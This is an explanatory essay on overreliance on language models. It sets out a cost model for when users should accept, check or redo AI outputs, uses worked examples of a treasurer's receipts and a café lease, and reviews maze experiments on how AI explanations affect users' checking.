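# The cost of checking and the definition of overreliance on language models

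## What does it mean to rely on a language model too much?

A café owner with a 40-page lease to sign might ask a language model for a one-page summary. The owner can then accept the summary and sign, check it against the lease first, or set it aside and read all 40 pages, making notes. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) describe much the same choice for anyone working with an AI system, who can rely on the output, verify it, or do the task alone.

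Researchers call accepting too much of a system's output overreliance, and the worry is older than chatbots. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, mentions the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not step in. For AI systems, most researchers now define overreliance as accepting an output that is wrong.

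### Trust, reliance and the four outcomes

Lee and See distinguish two things that people often confuse: "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They define trust as the attitude that something will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Trust makes people more likely to rely on something, but it does not determine whether they do. An operator may trust a machine and still leave it off because starting it takes more effort than it is worth.

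People can also rely on a language model they don't trust, and a questionnaire about trust would not detect that reliance. In *Although Powerful, it's not Infallible*, Visani Scozzi, Makri and Madhyastha (2026) watched 16 academic researchers use language models on their own research tasks. Nine said outright that they did not trust the models, but they used them anyway because the models were useful. The café owner may likewise think chatbots are unreliable and still sign based on the summary, because the landlord wants an answer by five o'clock.

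In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), people who reported more trust in chatbots were less likely to check answers elsewhere. The study gave 199 people six factual questions and a chatbot that was wrong on half of them, with a web search one click away. Eighty-two people opened a website other than an AI tool on every question, and 63 never did. Participants answered the trust questions after the task, so the experience may have influenced their answers.

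Since reliance is behaviour, researchers can sort it by what the user did and whether the output was correct. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu, in *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, lay out the standard table, which has four cells:

| | User accepts the output | User rejects the output |
|---|---|---|
| **Output is correct** | Correct reliance on the AI | Underreliance |
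| **Output is incorrect** | Overreliance | Correct self-reliance |

Experimenters measure the bottom row with the overreliance rate, which is the share of incorrect outputs that users accept. Suppose someone gets 50 answers from a model, 40 of them right and 10 wrong, and accepts 38 of the right ones and 6 of the wrong ones. The overreliance rate is 6 out of 10, or 60%. The 40 right answers do not affect this rate. They are used for the underreliance rate, the share of correct outputs that users reject, which here is 2 out of 40, or 5%. A person who accepts everything therefore has an overreliance rate of 100% whether the model errs on half its answers or on one in a thousand.

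Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately, and 13 of them reported an overreliance figure. They point out that such a figure includes cases where the person already believed the wrong answer before seeing the AI give the same one, so the AI may have changed nothing. For this reason, many experimenters now ask for a first answer, show the AI's advice, and then check whether the person switches.

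The rate also doesn't measure whether anyone checked. Yazan and colleagues recorded agreement whenever a participant's final answer matched the chatbot's, no matter how many other pages the participant had read. The number of other sites people opened had no detectable effect on whether they agreed with a wrong answer. This is not very surprising, because the experimenters had picked wrong answers that were common in search results. Someone could search in good faith, find the same mistake again, and be counted as overrelying on the chatbot.

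So overreliance in the standard sense differs from *unchecked acceptance*, which means acting on an output without verifying it, whether or not it is correct. When a model is usually right, most unchecked acceptances are of correct outputs, and those count as correct reliance in the table. The café owner who signs without opening the lease is therefore counted as relying correctly if the summary happens to be accurate.

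### What a check costs

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) defines verification as determining whether an answer is correct. In practice, this includes any work a user does to check the answer before acting on it. The work requires time, mental effort, access to the right sources, and enough knowledge to recognise an error, which together make up the verification cost.

The clearest evidence that lack of time keeps people from checking comes from lawyers. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) counted more than 1,000 court filings with case citations that AI tools had invented or garbled, and they cite cases in which attorneys told the court they had not had time to check.

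Mental effort is harder to observe, but Visani Scozzi and colleagues captured some of it in screen recordings. One participant wanted to check whether a paper discussed "mind perception theory", a phrase in ChatGPT's output. The participant copied the phrase, opened the paper, searched for it and found nothing, then removed the word "theory", searched again and found "mind perception". Text search failed for some other participants, partly because the model had reworded the source.

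An easy check can become expensive when the source is behind a paywall. American court opinions are in the public domain, but the federal courts' own system charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues report that commercial databases routinely bill up to $100 a query. Free collections have gaps. The main free database returned no result for 132 genuine citations in their test set, so a failed search there does not prove that a case is fictitious. The same check is much cheaper in Canada, where a single free database, CanLII, covers all the courts. A Canadian tribunal described checking whether a case exists as "a simple search on CanLII".

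Checking also takes expertise, which may be the requirement that people can do least about at short notice. In the interviews behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 38% of participants said that they always verify what a model tells them, 51% that they do so selectively and 11% that they never do. These are self-reports, and probably flattering ones. When participants did not verify, it appeared in most cases to be because they lacked the knowledge to do so. *Credible, Not Always Correct* (2026), an analysis of 153 Reddit accounts of people using AI for legal problems, found that most of the accounts do not mention checking. This is weak evidence that people didn't check, since they may have done so without mentioning it, but it fits the researchers' conclusion that the work of checking has moved to the people least equipped to do it.

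In a study of one group of professionals by Visani Scozzi and colleagues, participants noticed when something seemed wrong in a model's summary of a paper they already knew, and they checked it. The same participants often accepted summaries of unfamiliar papers without checking. Readers who don't know a paper often have the most need to check its summary and must also put the most effort into doing so.

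### Quick checks and slow ones

These verification costs matter relative to the cost of doing the task, meaning what the user would spend to produce the result without AI. An hour of checking is little if the task would have taken a week, but too much if it would have taken 50 minutes.

Checking an answer is sometimes much easier than finding one. If a program draws a route through a maze, a person can trace it to see whether it crosses a wall, while finding a route from scratch may mean exploring many dead ends. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, where finding a solution can take extremely long but confirming a proposed one is fast. A factual answer that comes with a quoted sentence from a trustworthy source is similarly easy to check, because the person only has to read that sentence. But if a drawn route crosses a wall, the person learns only that this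 route is wrong, and someone still has to solve the maze to establish whether it has a way out.

Fok and Weld think that most tasks are not like this. They treat ease of checking as a spectrum, on which a case's position depends on the person, the task and any explanation that comes with the answer. Vasconcelos and colleagues give an example near the hard end, a reading-comprehension question for which judging the AI's explanation takes a person about as much effort as answering the question. They make the same point about an AI that estimates the calories in a photographed meal and explains its estimate by listing a figure for each ingredient. Guessing the calories in each ingredient and adding them up is no easier than guessing the total.

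Some parts of a legal citation are harder to check than others. Anyone with a complete database can look up whether a case exists. Checking that a quotation is exact requires the text of the opinion, and checking the page number requires an edition with the official page numbers, which for many cases only the commercial databases have. Checking whether the case supports the argument requires reading and understanding the opinion. Liu and colleagues found errors of all these kinds in real filings.

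Mistakes in the lease summary also vary in how hard they are to find. Suppose it states that either side can end the lease on three months' notice, when clause 31 gives that right only to the landlord. If the summary cites clause 31, the owner can find the mistake in a minute; otherwise, the owner has to search the lease for the clause. Now suppose the summary leaves out a clause that makes the owner personally liable for the rent if the business fails. Every line of the summary may be true, so the owner has no false statement to check. The owner wanted a summary to avoid reading the lease, but reading it is the only sure way to discover the omission.

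Links to sources help with the first problem but hardly with the last. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) notes that commercial tools such as Google's NotebookLM now show citations and open the source in a side panel, but users must still connect each statement to its evidence by hand.

### What language models changed

The four-cell table comes from research on older decision aids. These typically gave a single verdict, such as that a defendant would or would not reoffend, and the user agreed or disagreed. Passi and colleagues note that most research of this kind assumes that someone knows the right answer and that an output is either wholly right or wholly wrong. Both assumptions often fail for a page of prose from a language model.

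One participant in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues noticed that a summary named the model as GPT-4 when the paper had used GPT-4v, but let the error stand because, for the purpose at hand, "it amounts to the same thing". In the table, this counts as accepting an incorrect output. It would be unreasonable to call it a failure of scrutiny, though, because the participant spotted the error and judged it harmless.

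Length also weakens a partial check. Bańka and Chudziak (2026), in *More Claims, Less Evidence*, calculate by how much. They assume even odds that a text is free of errors, and that a faulty text contains exactly two false claims. A reader who checks 5 of 10 claims and finds no errors can be about 82% confident that the text is clean. If the text has 80 claims, the same 5 checks raise confidence from 50% to only about 53%, and reaching 80% takes 40 checks. The calculation also assumes that the reader picks claims at random and never misjudges one. A real tenant would check the rent and the notice period first, which ought to work better than random selection for the errors that matter most, but would also misread some clauses.

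The errors are also hard to recognize. Passi and colleagues warn that users tend to treat the fluency, length and speed of an output as signs that it is accurate. In the experiment behind *Is That Clear?* (2026), people judged responses from a language model, some of which broke a constraint they were supposed to meet. People spent no longer reviewing the faulty responses than the sound ones, although this result cannot rule out a small difference.

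Finally, there is often no single moment of acceptance for researchers to record. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, point out that people use these models over many turns, asking, revising and asking again, so the model's influence may lie in how a question is framed or in a phrase that stays through three drafts. A user may keep the structure of an answer and throw out half its facts. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest tracking how much of a text users keep and whether they verify it. But most researchers still infer overreliance from whether people adopt correct or incorrect outputs, according to *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026). The paper adds that it isn't feasible to design a separate outcome measure for every use, from trip planning to programming.

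The standard definition of overreliance, accepting an incorrect output, ignores how much work it would have taken to find the error, and better measurement would not fix this. If two café owners each sign a lease on the basis of a language model's faulty summary, the definition treats them alike, even if one error was much easier to find. Suppose the first summary gave the wrong notice period but cited the clause, so the owner could have caught the error in a minute. The second left out the owner's personal liability, which only a full reading of the lease would have revealed. Ibrahim and colleagues record a broader common usage, under which overreliance also includes delegating to a system when delegation is "undesirable", but this leaves open what makes delegation undesirable. The first owner was careless by almost anyone's standard, but it is unclear whether the second relied on the model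 too much or took a reasonable risk that turned out badly.

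## When does it pay to accept an answer without checking it?

One way to tell a reasonable risk from a careless one is to compare what the user stood to lose, on average, by accepting the output, by checking it, and by doing the task without AI.

When checking an answer takes about as long as producing one, checking usually saves no time. That isn't a sufficient reason to accept the answer unchecked, although it is a popular one, because a busy person can also ignore the AI and do the task themselves. Doing so is often the better choice when a mistake would be serious.

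### What each option costs

Take the treasurer of a small club who wants last year's spending added up from a box of receipts, and who has asked a language model to do it. The comparison needs six numbers:

| Symbol | Meaning | Treasurer's value |
|---|---|---|
| p | AI accuracy, the chance that the AI's output is correct | 0.95 |
| q | Own accuracy, the chance that the user's own work would be correct | 1 |
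| e | Detection rate, the chance that checking reveals an error that is there | 0.9 |
| c_w | Cost of doing the task without AI | 30 minutes |
| c_v | Verification cost | 25 or 5 minutes |
| L | Loss from acting on a wrong output | 300 or 3,000 minutes |

Only the treasurer bears the loss, which is measured in minutes of their time. A mistake in the total leads to 300 minutes of corrections and apologies if the total goes into the club newsletter, or 3,000 minutes of dealing with the funder if it goes into a grant claim.

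Accepting takes no effort, so it costs something only when the output is wrong:

Cost of accepting = (1 − p)L

Doing the task alone always takes c_w, and the user may still get it wrong:

Cost of doing it alone = c_w + (1 − q)L

A user who checks always pays c_v. If the output is correct, that is the end of it. If the output is wrong, the check catches the error with chance e, and the user then does the task from scratch. With chance 1 − e the check misses the error, and the user suffers the full loss. So:

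Cost of checking = c_v + (1 − p)[e(c_w + (1 − q)L) + (1 − e)L]

Setting this below the cost of accepting and cancelling terms gives the condition under which checking beats accepting:

c_v < (1 − p) · e · (qL − c_w)

The first two factors on the right are the chance that there is an error and the chance that the check catches it. The bracket is the value of catching it, since the user avoids the loss L with chance q but spends c_w redoing the work. If c_w is larger than qL, even a check that takes no effort is useless, because redoing the work would be worse than living with the mistake.

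These formulas assume that checking never leads the user to reject a correct output, but it sometimes does, as when a lawyer searches a free database for a genuine case and finds nothing. If a check wrongly rejects 5% of correct totals, the treasurer spends an extra 1.4 minutes on average recounting receipts. The formulas also assume that the user redoes the whole task after rejecting an output. A treasurer who finds one misread receipt can correct that line and keep the rest, so checking takes less time overall than the formulas imply.

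*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) has the closest published version of this model, built to study where a worker's interests diverge from an employer's. Its "verification surplus" is the right side of the condition above minus the left, with L split into the benefit the worker misses and the penalty for failing. The worker in that model also chooses how hard to check. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) gives simulated users the same three options and adds answers that are partly right.

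### The treasurer's choice in minutes

For the newsletter, accepting costs 0.05 × 300 = 15 minutes on average. A 25-minute check costs 25 + 0.05 × (0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 300) = 27.85 minutes. The other figures follow in the same way:

| Loss if wrong | Time to check | Accept | Check | Do it alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 15 | 27.85 | 30 | Accept |
| 300 | 5 | 15 | 7.85 | 30 | Check |
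| 3,000 | 25 | 150 | 41.35 | 30 | Do it alone |
| 3,000 | 5 | 150 | 21.35 | 30 | Check |

For the newsletter, a treasurer facing a 25-minute check should therefore accept the total as it stands. On average, one total in 20 will be wrong, and the treasurer will accept every wrong one, so the overreliance rate is 100%, the worst possible score. But the treasurer's *regret*, the expected value lost by not choosing the best available option, is zero, because no other option has a higher expected value once effort is counted.

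Biswas proves a general version of this point. Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time, partly right 10% and wrong 10%, and accepting its answers is the best choice. Someone who always accepts them has no regret, but their overreliance is still 0.15 on a measure that counts a partly right answer as half an error.

A small difference can also change the best choice. For the newsletter, checking beats accepting if it takes less than 0.05 × 0.9 × 270 = 12.15 minutes, so a treasurer who needs 12 minutes to check should do so, and one who needs 13 should not. Their expected costs are almost the same (14.85 and 15 minutes), but members receive a wrong total 0.5% of the time in the first case and 5% in the second. Huang and colleagues call such jumps phase transitions, and show that they don't depend on the particular formulas used for the cost and power of a check.

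### When checking takes as long as the task

Now suppose checking takes the full 30 minutes. If the treasurer's own work is always right, the popular argument is correct that checking cannot be the best choice, whatever the stakes. Checking takes as long as adding up the receipts by hand, and if there is an error, it has a one-in-ten chance of missing it.

What remains is a choice between accepting and doing the task alone, and with reliable own work, accepting wins only if the expected loss is smaller than the cost of the task:

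(1 − p)L < c_w

For the treasurer, accepting without checking saves time on average only if the loss from an error is below 30 ÷ 0.05 = 600 minutes. The loss is below that for the newsletter and far above it for the grant claim. In the table's third row, checking takes nearly as long as the task, but someone who accepted the answer for that reason would lose 150 minutes on average to save 30.

Vasconcelos and colleagues write that if checking an explanation takes about as much effort as the task, people will sometimes skip checking, "either by overrelying or by completing the task alone". But their framework groups checking and working alone together as "engaging with the task" and contrasts both with relying on the AI, which mostly obscures the difference between them. The argument may well be right as a prediction that people will often accept the answer in this situation. Justifying that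 choice requires the extra premise that the expected loss is below c_w.

Voting deadlines are a good example because checking one means looking it up on the election office's website, which is also how one would find it without AI. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), a summary of NPR's reporting, reports that in October 2026, 13.9% of chatbot answers about voting logistics were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Suppose the lookup takes three minutes and the official page is right. Accepting the chatbot's answer then makes sense only for someone who would give up less than 3 ÷ 0.059, or about 51 minutes, to avoid being misled. Most people who want to vote would presumably give up more than that, so they should go straight to the website. Error rates in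 the same study also varied by chatbot, with Claude giving wrong or outdated information on voting questions one time in three and ChatGPT one time in ten, although Anthropic and OpenAI disputed parts of the findings.

The café owner whose summary left out the clause on personal liability is in much the same position. Suppose reading the whole lease takes three hours and 95% of such summaries are sound. Signing after reading only the summary is reasonable if a faulty summary would create less than 60 hours of extra work for the owner on average. Many faults are harmless, which lowers the average, but an owner who is personally liable for several years' rent could have to work far more than 60 hours to cover it. With these numbers, I expect most owners would be better off reading the lease. If only one summary in a thousand were faulty, the threshold would rise to 3,000 hours, and signing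 would be much easier to defend.

It is hard to say how often checking an answer takes as much work as doing the task. In the pilot study behind *On the Influence of Artificial Intelligence on Human Problem-Solving* (2025), participants reported whether they could solve problems on their own and whether they could verify an answer. For simple problems, all of them said they could find the solution and 86.4% felt able to verify it. For complex problems, the figures were 63.6% and 59.1%. In both cases, fewer people felt able to verify an answer than to find one, the reverse of what one might expect. But these are self-assessments, and the percentages fit a group of only 22 people, so the gap on complex problems would be a single person.

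### When the user also makes mistakes

So far we have assumed that the treasurer's own sums are always right. If they aren't, even a laborious check can be worthwhile, because redoing the task gives a second answer to compare with the first.

If the treasurer is as accurate as the model (q = 0.95) and checking takes the full 30 minutes, accepting the model's answer for the grant claim still costs 150 minutes on average. Doing the task alone now costs 180, because the treasurer is also wrong one time in 20. Checking costs only 53.1. A wrong total gets through only if the model makes a mistake and either the check misses it or the treasurer's recount is also wrong. The chance of that is about 0.7%, compared with 5% for the model or the treasurer working alone.

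This benefit depends on the model's mistakes being independent of the treasurer's, which Huang and colleagues also assume. If both the model and the treasurer misread a smudged receipt, the recount adds little. A fallible treasurer's recount will also sometimes disagree with a correct total, and the formula leaves out the extra time needed to work out which of the two is right.

The user's own accuracy also affects whether they should accept the AI's answer or do the task alone. In general, accepting is better when (q − p)L is less than c_w. This always holds when the AI is at least as accurate as the user, so such a user has no reason to do the task alone if they only want the answer. Three hours of reading protects a café owner only if they would recognise a liability clause.

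### What error rate should a user assume?

The value of p in the example is close to a rate OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025. In *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, 4.8% of responses from the model's reasoning version contained at least one major incorrect claim. Published rates vary widely, though, and a user needs the rate for the kind of question they are asking.

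*JFinBench* (2026), which tests models on Japanese financial certification exams, shows how much an average can hide. Without tools and at its low effort setting, GPT-6 Astra answered 92.1% of questions correctly across six exams, but its scores ranged from 72% on one exam to 100% on another. Suppose a task has the treasurer's other numbers and a loss of 300 minutes:

| AI accuracy | Accept | Do it alone | What to do |
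|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 30 | Accept |
| 92.1% | 23.7 | 30 | Check if it takes under 19 minutes, otherwise accept |
| 72% | 84 | 30 | Check if it takes under 14 minutes, otherwise do it alone |

So three different policies make sense for the same model at the same setting, depending on the subject. Someone who relied on the average score would accept too many unchecked answers in the subject where the model scores 72%, and would waste time checking answers where it scores 100%.

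Accuracy can also change from day to day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports what happened when the British fact-checking charity asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Many answers were reliable, but some presented outdated information as current, and one model stopped giving an answer that had been coherent. On election questions more generally, Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) found factual errors in nearly 36% of answers from four chatbots, a much worse result than the voting study's. Other published rates don't estimate p. For example, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) tests factuality on conversations that users had flagged for errors, which the company says are not representative of normal use.

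Higher accuracy lowers the maximum value of a check because there are fewer errors to find. Checking can become harder at the same time, as seems to have happened with Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that the start-up Oumi ran more than 4,000 factual questions through Google Search and found that accuracy rose from 85% to 91% when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3. The share of correct answers that the linked sources did not fully support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google objected that the study had "serious holes", and a spokesperson argued that the questions were unlike what people really search for. If the result holds, both changes make it more attractive to accept an answer without checking, even though harder checking does not make the answers any better.

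### Higher stakes and weaker checks

People seem to know that stakes matter. In the interviews behind *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, one participant described verifying information "if it really has to be correct", such as for a university essay. In the model, though, higher stakes stop being a reason to check beyond a certain point.

With a five-minute check, the treasurer should accept the answer when the loss is below about 141 minutes, check it when the loss is between 141 and 4,730 minutes, and do the task alone above that. At very high stakes, even a one-in-ten chance of missing an error is too much, and half an hour of adding up receipts is short by comparison. With a 25-minute check, checking is best only for losses between about 586 and 730 minutes. When checking takes nearly as long as doing the task and the user's own work is reliable, checking is the best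 choice only in a narrow range of losses, with accepting the answer better below it and ignoring the AI better above it.

A weak check has a similar effect, even if it is fast. With an instant check that caught 80% of errors, the grant claim would still take the treasurer 31.2 minutes on average, because the missed errors would take up so much time. Doing the task by hand takes 30 minutes. A quick skim of a lease summary probably catches well under 80% of omissions, so it is a poor substitute for reading a serious lease.

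### Partial, staged and spot checks

A user can also check for a while and then stop. Huang and colleagues assume that checking has diminishing returns, because users find obvious errors in the first few minutes, while later checks require recalculation, outside sources or an expert. The rule is then to keep checking as long as the next few minutes are worth more than the time and effort they take.

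Suppose every five minutes of checking finds half of the remaining errors. For the newsletter, the first five minutes save the treasurer an expected 6.75 minutes and the next five save only 3.4, so the treasurer should stop after five. For the grant claim, the fourth round still saves 9.3 minutes but the fifth saves only 4.6, less than the time it takes, so the treasurer should stop after 20 minutes. The expected total is then 30.8 minutes, so doing the sums by hand from the start would have been slightly quicker, even though each round of checking saved more time than it took.

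Someone with many outputs to review can also choose which ones to check. *The Checking Problem* (2026) looks at this choice for AI tools in regulated firms. If a tool gave no sign of its confidence, reviewers had no basis for skipping anything and had to check 100% of its output. Requiring the tool to cite sources and state its confidence cut this to 49%, and errors stayed within the set limit in 17 of 20 configurations. Having the tool also verify its own work cut the figure to 44%, but took 2.3 times as long and was the only setup to exceed the limit. Reviewers had to check everything in the first case because the limit on errors was fixed. Someone with no such limit, who only weighs the effort of checking against the harm from errors, might check none of the same tool's output.

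A quick check can show whether a longer one is needed. Suppose the treasurer first spends two minutes comparing the model's total with last year's, which raises doubts about 80% of wrong totals and 10% of correct ones. The treasurer accepts totals that look normal and adds up the receipts by hand when one looks odd. For the newsletter, this routine loses about 9 minutes on average, with 2 for the comparison, 4 for recounts and 3 for missed errors. Accepting every total loses 15, so the routine is worthwhile even though a full 25-minute check was not. For the grant claim, the routine loses 36 minutes because missed errors do much more harm, so the treasurer should still add up the receipts by hand.

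*When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) gives the general form of this routine for automated systems, where the cheap check might be a second model scoring the answer and the expensive one a human expert. The best policy uses two thresholds. The system accepts an answer if its score from the cheap check is above the upper threshold, rejects it if the score is below the lower one, and uses the expensive check in between. On Sudoku puzzles, this method was as reliable as using the expensive check on every answer, but used it about half as often.

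One weakness of such a routine is that nobody rechecks the answers it accepts, so if the cheap check is too lenient, the errors go unnoticed. Hajihashemi and Shen (2026), in *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints*, therefore send a small random share of accepted answers to the expensive check. The results don't change those decisions, but they show whether the threshold needs adjusting.

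For a person, too, spot checks are useful mainly for what they reveal about p for later outputs, which the one-off formula doesn't count. If a user thoroughly checks 59 randomly chosen outputs and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 5%. At five minutes each, this takes nearly five hours, which makes sense for someone who will use the same tool on thousands of similar documents but not for someone with one lease.

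A spot check is also a waste if the user will carry on the same way whatever it shows. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), language models had to decide whether to pay for a test of either of two collaborators before a task. In 32 of 74 scenarios, the best choice was to test neither. The models ran 108 unnecessary tests in total, and 107 of them gave real information about a collaborator that was going to stay in place whatever the result.

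### Where these ideas come from

Economists have long treated information as something that takes money or effort to get. In 1961 George Stigler described shoppers who look for a lower price until the expected saving from asking one more seller is no longer worth the trouble. The treasurer who stops checking after five minutes follows the same rule. Huang and colleagues draw on related research about when an institution should pay to inspect people who might misreport. Those inspections are meant to deter lying, whereas a user checks a chatbot only to avoid acting on a mistake.

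The economist Christopher Sims's theory of *rational inattention* extends this to information that is free to obtain but takes attention to absorb. Because attention is limited, it can be rational to ignore facts in plain sight. Sims measured attention by how much it reduces a person's uncertainty. On this view, even people who choose well will make mistakes, but they should make fewer when the consequences are worse. A source link under a chatbot's answer is easy to click, but reading the page takes attention, so a user may sensibly leave it unread.

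Vasconcelos and colleagues base their framework on a similar idea from psychology, the effort-accuracy trade-off. People choose how to think about a problem by weighing how well each approach is likely to work against how tiring it is. They also tend to be "satisficers", who put in just enough effort to get an acceptable result rather than the best one.

Satisficing makes practical sense here because estimating p, e and L also takes work, and a user may get them badly wrong. A simple habit, such as checking anything that involves money, will sometimes give a worse result than the ideal choice, but it takes no calculation. A treasurer who spent ten minutes deciding whether to do a five-minute check would have saved time by just doing it.

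## Do people check more when checking gets cheaper?

People may check more when checking takes less effort or when a mistake would have worse consequences for them, roughly as if they had worked out what the check was worth, though hardly anyone does. The main evidence comes from five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which people solved mazes with help from an AI.

Vasconcelos and colleagues wanted to explain why AI explanations had left overreliance unchanged or made it worse in earlier experiments, even though explanations should make wrong answers easier to notice. They argue that overreliance is a strategic choice, whereas some researchers had blamed cognitive biases or thought that explanations simply made an AI seem more trustworthy. In their view, people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit of getting it right, though not always consciously. The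 explanations in earlier experiments had often taken about as much effort to check as the task took to do, so people had little reason to change their behaviour. By this account, an explanation that made checking much easier than doing the task should reduce overreliance.

### The maze task

Each maze had four possible exits, only one of them correct. The AI suggested an exit, and then the participant chose one. Someone guessing at random among four exits agrees with a wrong suggestion only 25% of the time, compared with 50% if there are two, so agreement is better evidence that the person is following the AI. Mazes also require no expertise, and researchers can make them harder by making them bigger. The easy mazes were 10×10 grids, the medium ones 25×25 and the hard ones 50×50.

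The researchers simulated the AI and decided in advance which suggestions would be wrong. It was right on 80% of mazes, close to the 83.5% that people got right alone in pilot studies. If the AI had been much better than people, accepting every suggestion would have been an excellent strategy.

Participants practised first, alone and then with the AI, and learned after each practice maze whether they had been right. In the main part they got no feedback, and nobody told them how accurate the AI was. They received $4 for about 20 minutes, and in the first three studies their pay did not depend on their answers.

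Some participants saw only the AI's suggested exit. Others also saw its route, either highlighted on the maze or written beside it as a list of moves ("left, up, right"). Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so anyone who followed it carefully could find the error.

### Harder mazes and clearer routes

Study 1 had 340 participants. Half saw the suggestion alone, and half saw it with a highlighted route. Within each half, some people did 30 easy and medium mazes, six of them with wrong suggestions, and the others did 15 hard mazes, three of them with wrong suggestions. Study 2 added 170 people who got the written route. The main results were:

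| Change | Fall in overreliance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Easy maze instead of medium, suggestion only | 3.97 | 2.53 to 5.48 |
| Adding a highlighted route, easy maze | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
| Adding a highlighted route, medium maze | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Adding a highlighted route, hard maze | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Highlighted route instead of written, medium maze | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
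| Highlighted route instead of written, hard maze | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |

These figures are coefficients from a statistical model, not percentage points. The paper's appendix gives the formulas but doesn't name the scale. One interval in Study 3 extends to 153.76, which is too large for a difference between two percentages. The scale is almost certainly log-odds, which is usual for yes-or-no outcomes. If so, 1.74 means the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion in a hard maze were about 5.7 times as high without the route as with it. Someone who accepted half of the wrong suggestions without the route would accept about 15% with it.

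Without a route, people accepted far more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in easy ones. *Guided By AI* (2024), a study of data exploration, found a similar effect of difficulty. When the task was hard, 2.97% of the AI suggestions that people accepted were irrelevant, compared with 1.45% when it was easy.

The highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance in the hard maze, where it also made people more accurate overall. Vasconcelos and colleagues predicted that it would reduce overreliance in the medium maze too, but this prediction failed, since the interval for that effect includes zero. They suggest that the medium maze wasn't hard enough for the route to save much effort. They also expected the route to matter less to people who enjoy effortful thinking, but found no sign of this in the hard maze.

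For the easy maze, the paper predicted that the route would make no difference, and it counts this prediction as confirmed. But the interval is even wider than the one for the medium maze and includes effects as large as the estimate for the hard maze. The three estimates rise with difficulty, as expected from the theory, but they are too imprecise to show that the route helps more in harder mazes.

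The comparison between highlighted and written routes is more convincing. Both gave the same moves and contained the same errors, but the written route took more work to check because participants had to match each word to a step in the maze. People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with the highlighted route. In an exploratory analysis, the written route neither reduced nor increased overreliance compared with no route. The lack of an increase also counts against the idea that any explanation makes people trust an AI more.

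Study 3 made the errors even more obvious to 31 additional people, all doing hard mazes. For 16 of them the highlighted path stopped at a wall, and for the other 15 it continued in blue. Those 15 accepted none of the wrong suggestions, an overreliance rate of 0%.

None of the 15 people accepted a wrong suggestion, but each saw only three, for a total of 45 decisions. That result is statistically compatible with as many as 18% of people accepting at least one wrong suggestion. It also produces meaningless coefficients, around 40 with intervals reaching past 150, because the log-odds of an event that never happens are negative infinity. The path that stopped at the wall clearly beat having no route, but it did not clearly beat the ordinary highlighted path.

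The studies also shared participants, so their listed sample sizes (340, 340, 286, 114 and 76) add up to 1,156 even though only 731 people took part. Study 2 reused the group from Study 1 that saw highlighted routes, and Study 3 reused the hard-maze groups from both. If the people who saw highlighted routes in Study 1 happened to be unusually careful, the results of all three studies would be too favourable to those routes. Study 4 eases this concern because it repeated the hard-maze comparison with new people and found a larger effect (2.47, with an interval from 1.72 to 3.36).

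### Paying for correct answers

Study 4 mainly tested whether money changed behaviour. All 114 participants did hard mazes, earning a bonus of $0.01 for each correct answer in one half of the session and $0.50 in the other. Overreliance was lower with the higher bonus by 0.93 on the log-odds scale (0.41 to 1.46), which would reduce a rate of 50% to about 28%. Each person saw only two wrong suggestions at each bonus level, so the result is better evidence about the group than about any individual.

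At $4 for 20 minutes, these participants' time was worth 20 cents a minute. The suggestions were wrong a quarter of the time, so even a check that always led to the right exit would have earned them an average of only 0.25 cents at the low bonus and 12.5 cents at the high one. They would have earned the same from less than a second of work and about 37 seconds of work, respectively. Someone who cared only about money should therefore have accepted every suggestion at the low bonus, and checked at the high bonus only if it took less than about 37 seconds.

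In the first three studies, the people who saw the blue path caught every error, even though correct answers earned them nothing. By the same logic, nobody in those studies should have checked. Participants evidently had other reasons to get the answer right, and some said they enjoyed the mazes.

### Putting a price on an explanation

Study 5 measured how many credits people would give up for a route. It adapted *cognitive effort discounting*, a procedure from psychology that measures how much money someone will give up to avoid mental effort. The 76 new participants first worked with the AI and then made five choices. Each time, they could earn 100 credits for doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion, or fewer credits for doing one with the suggestion and a route.

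The first offer for the maze with the route was 50 credits, and each later offer depended on the last choice. If Rₜ is the current offer, the next one is:

- (Rₜ + 100) / 2 if the participant chose the maze without the route
- (Rₜ + Rₜ₋₁) / 2 if the participant chose the maze with the route

R₀ is set at 0. Someone who turns down 50 credits is offered 75, and if they accept that, the next offer is 62.5. After five choices, the rule gives a final figure, R₆, and the route's value is 100 − R₆. A person who always refuses the route ends at about 98 credits, so the route is worth less than 2 credits to them.

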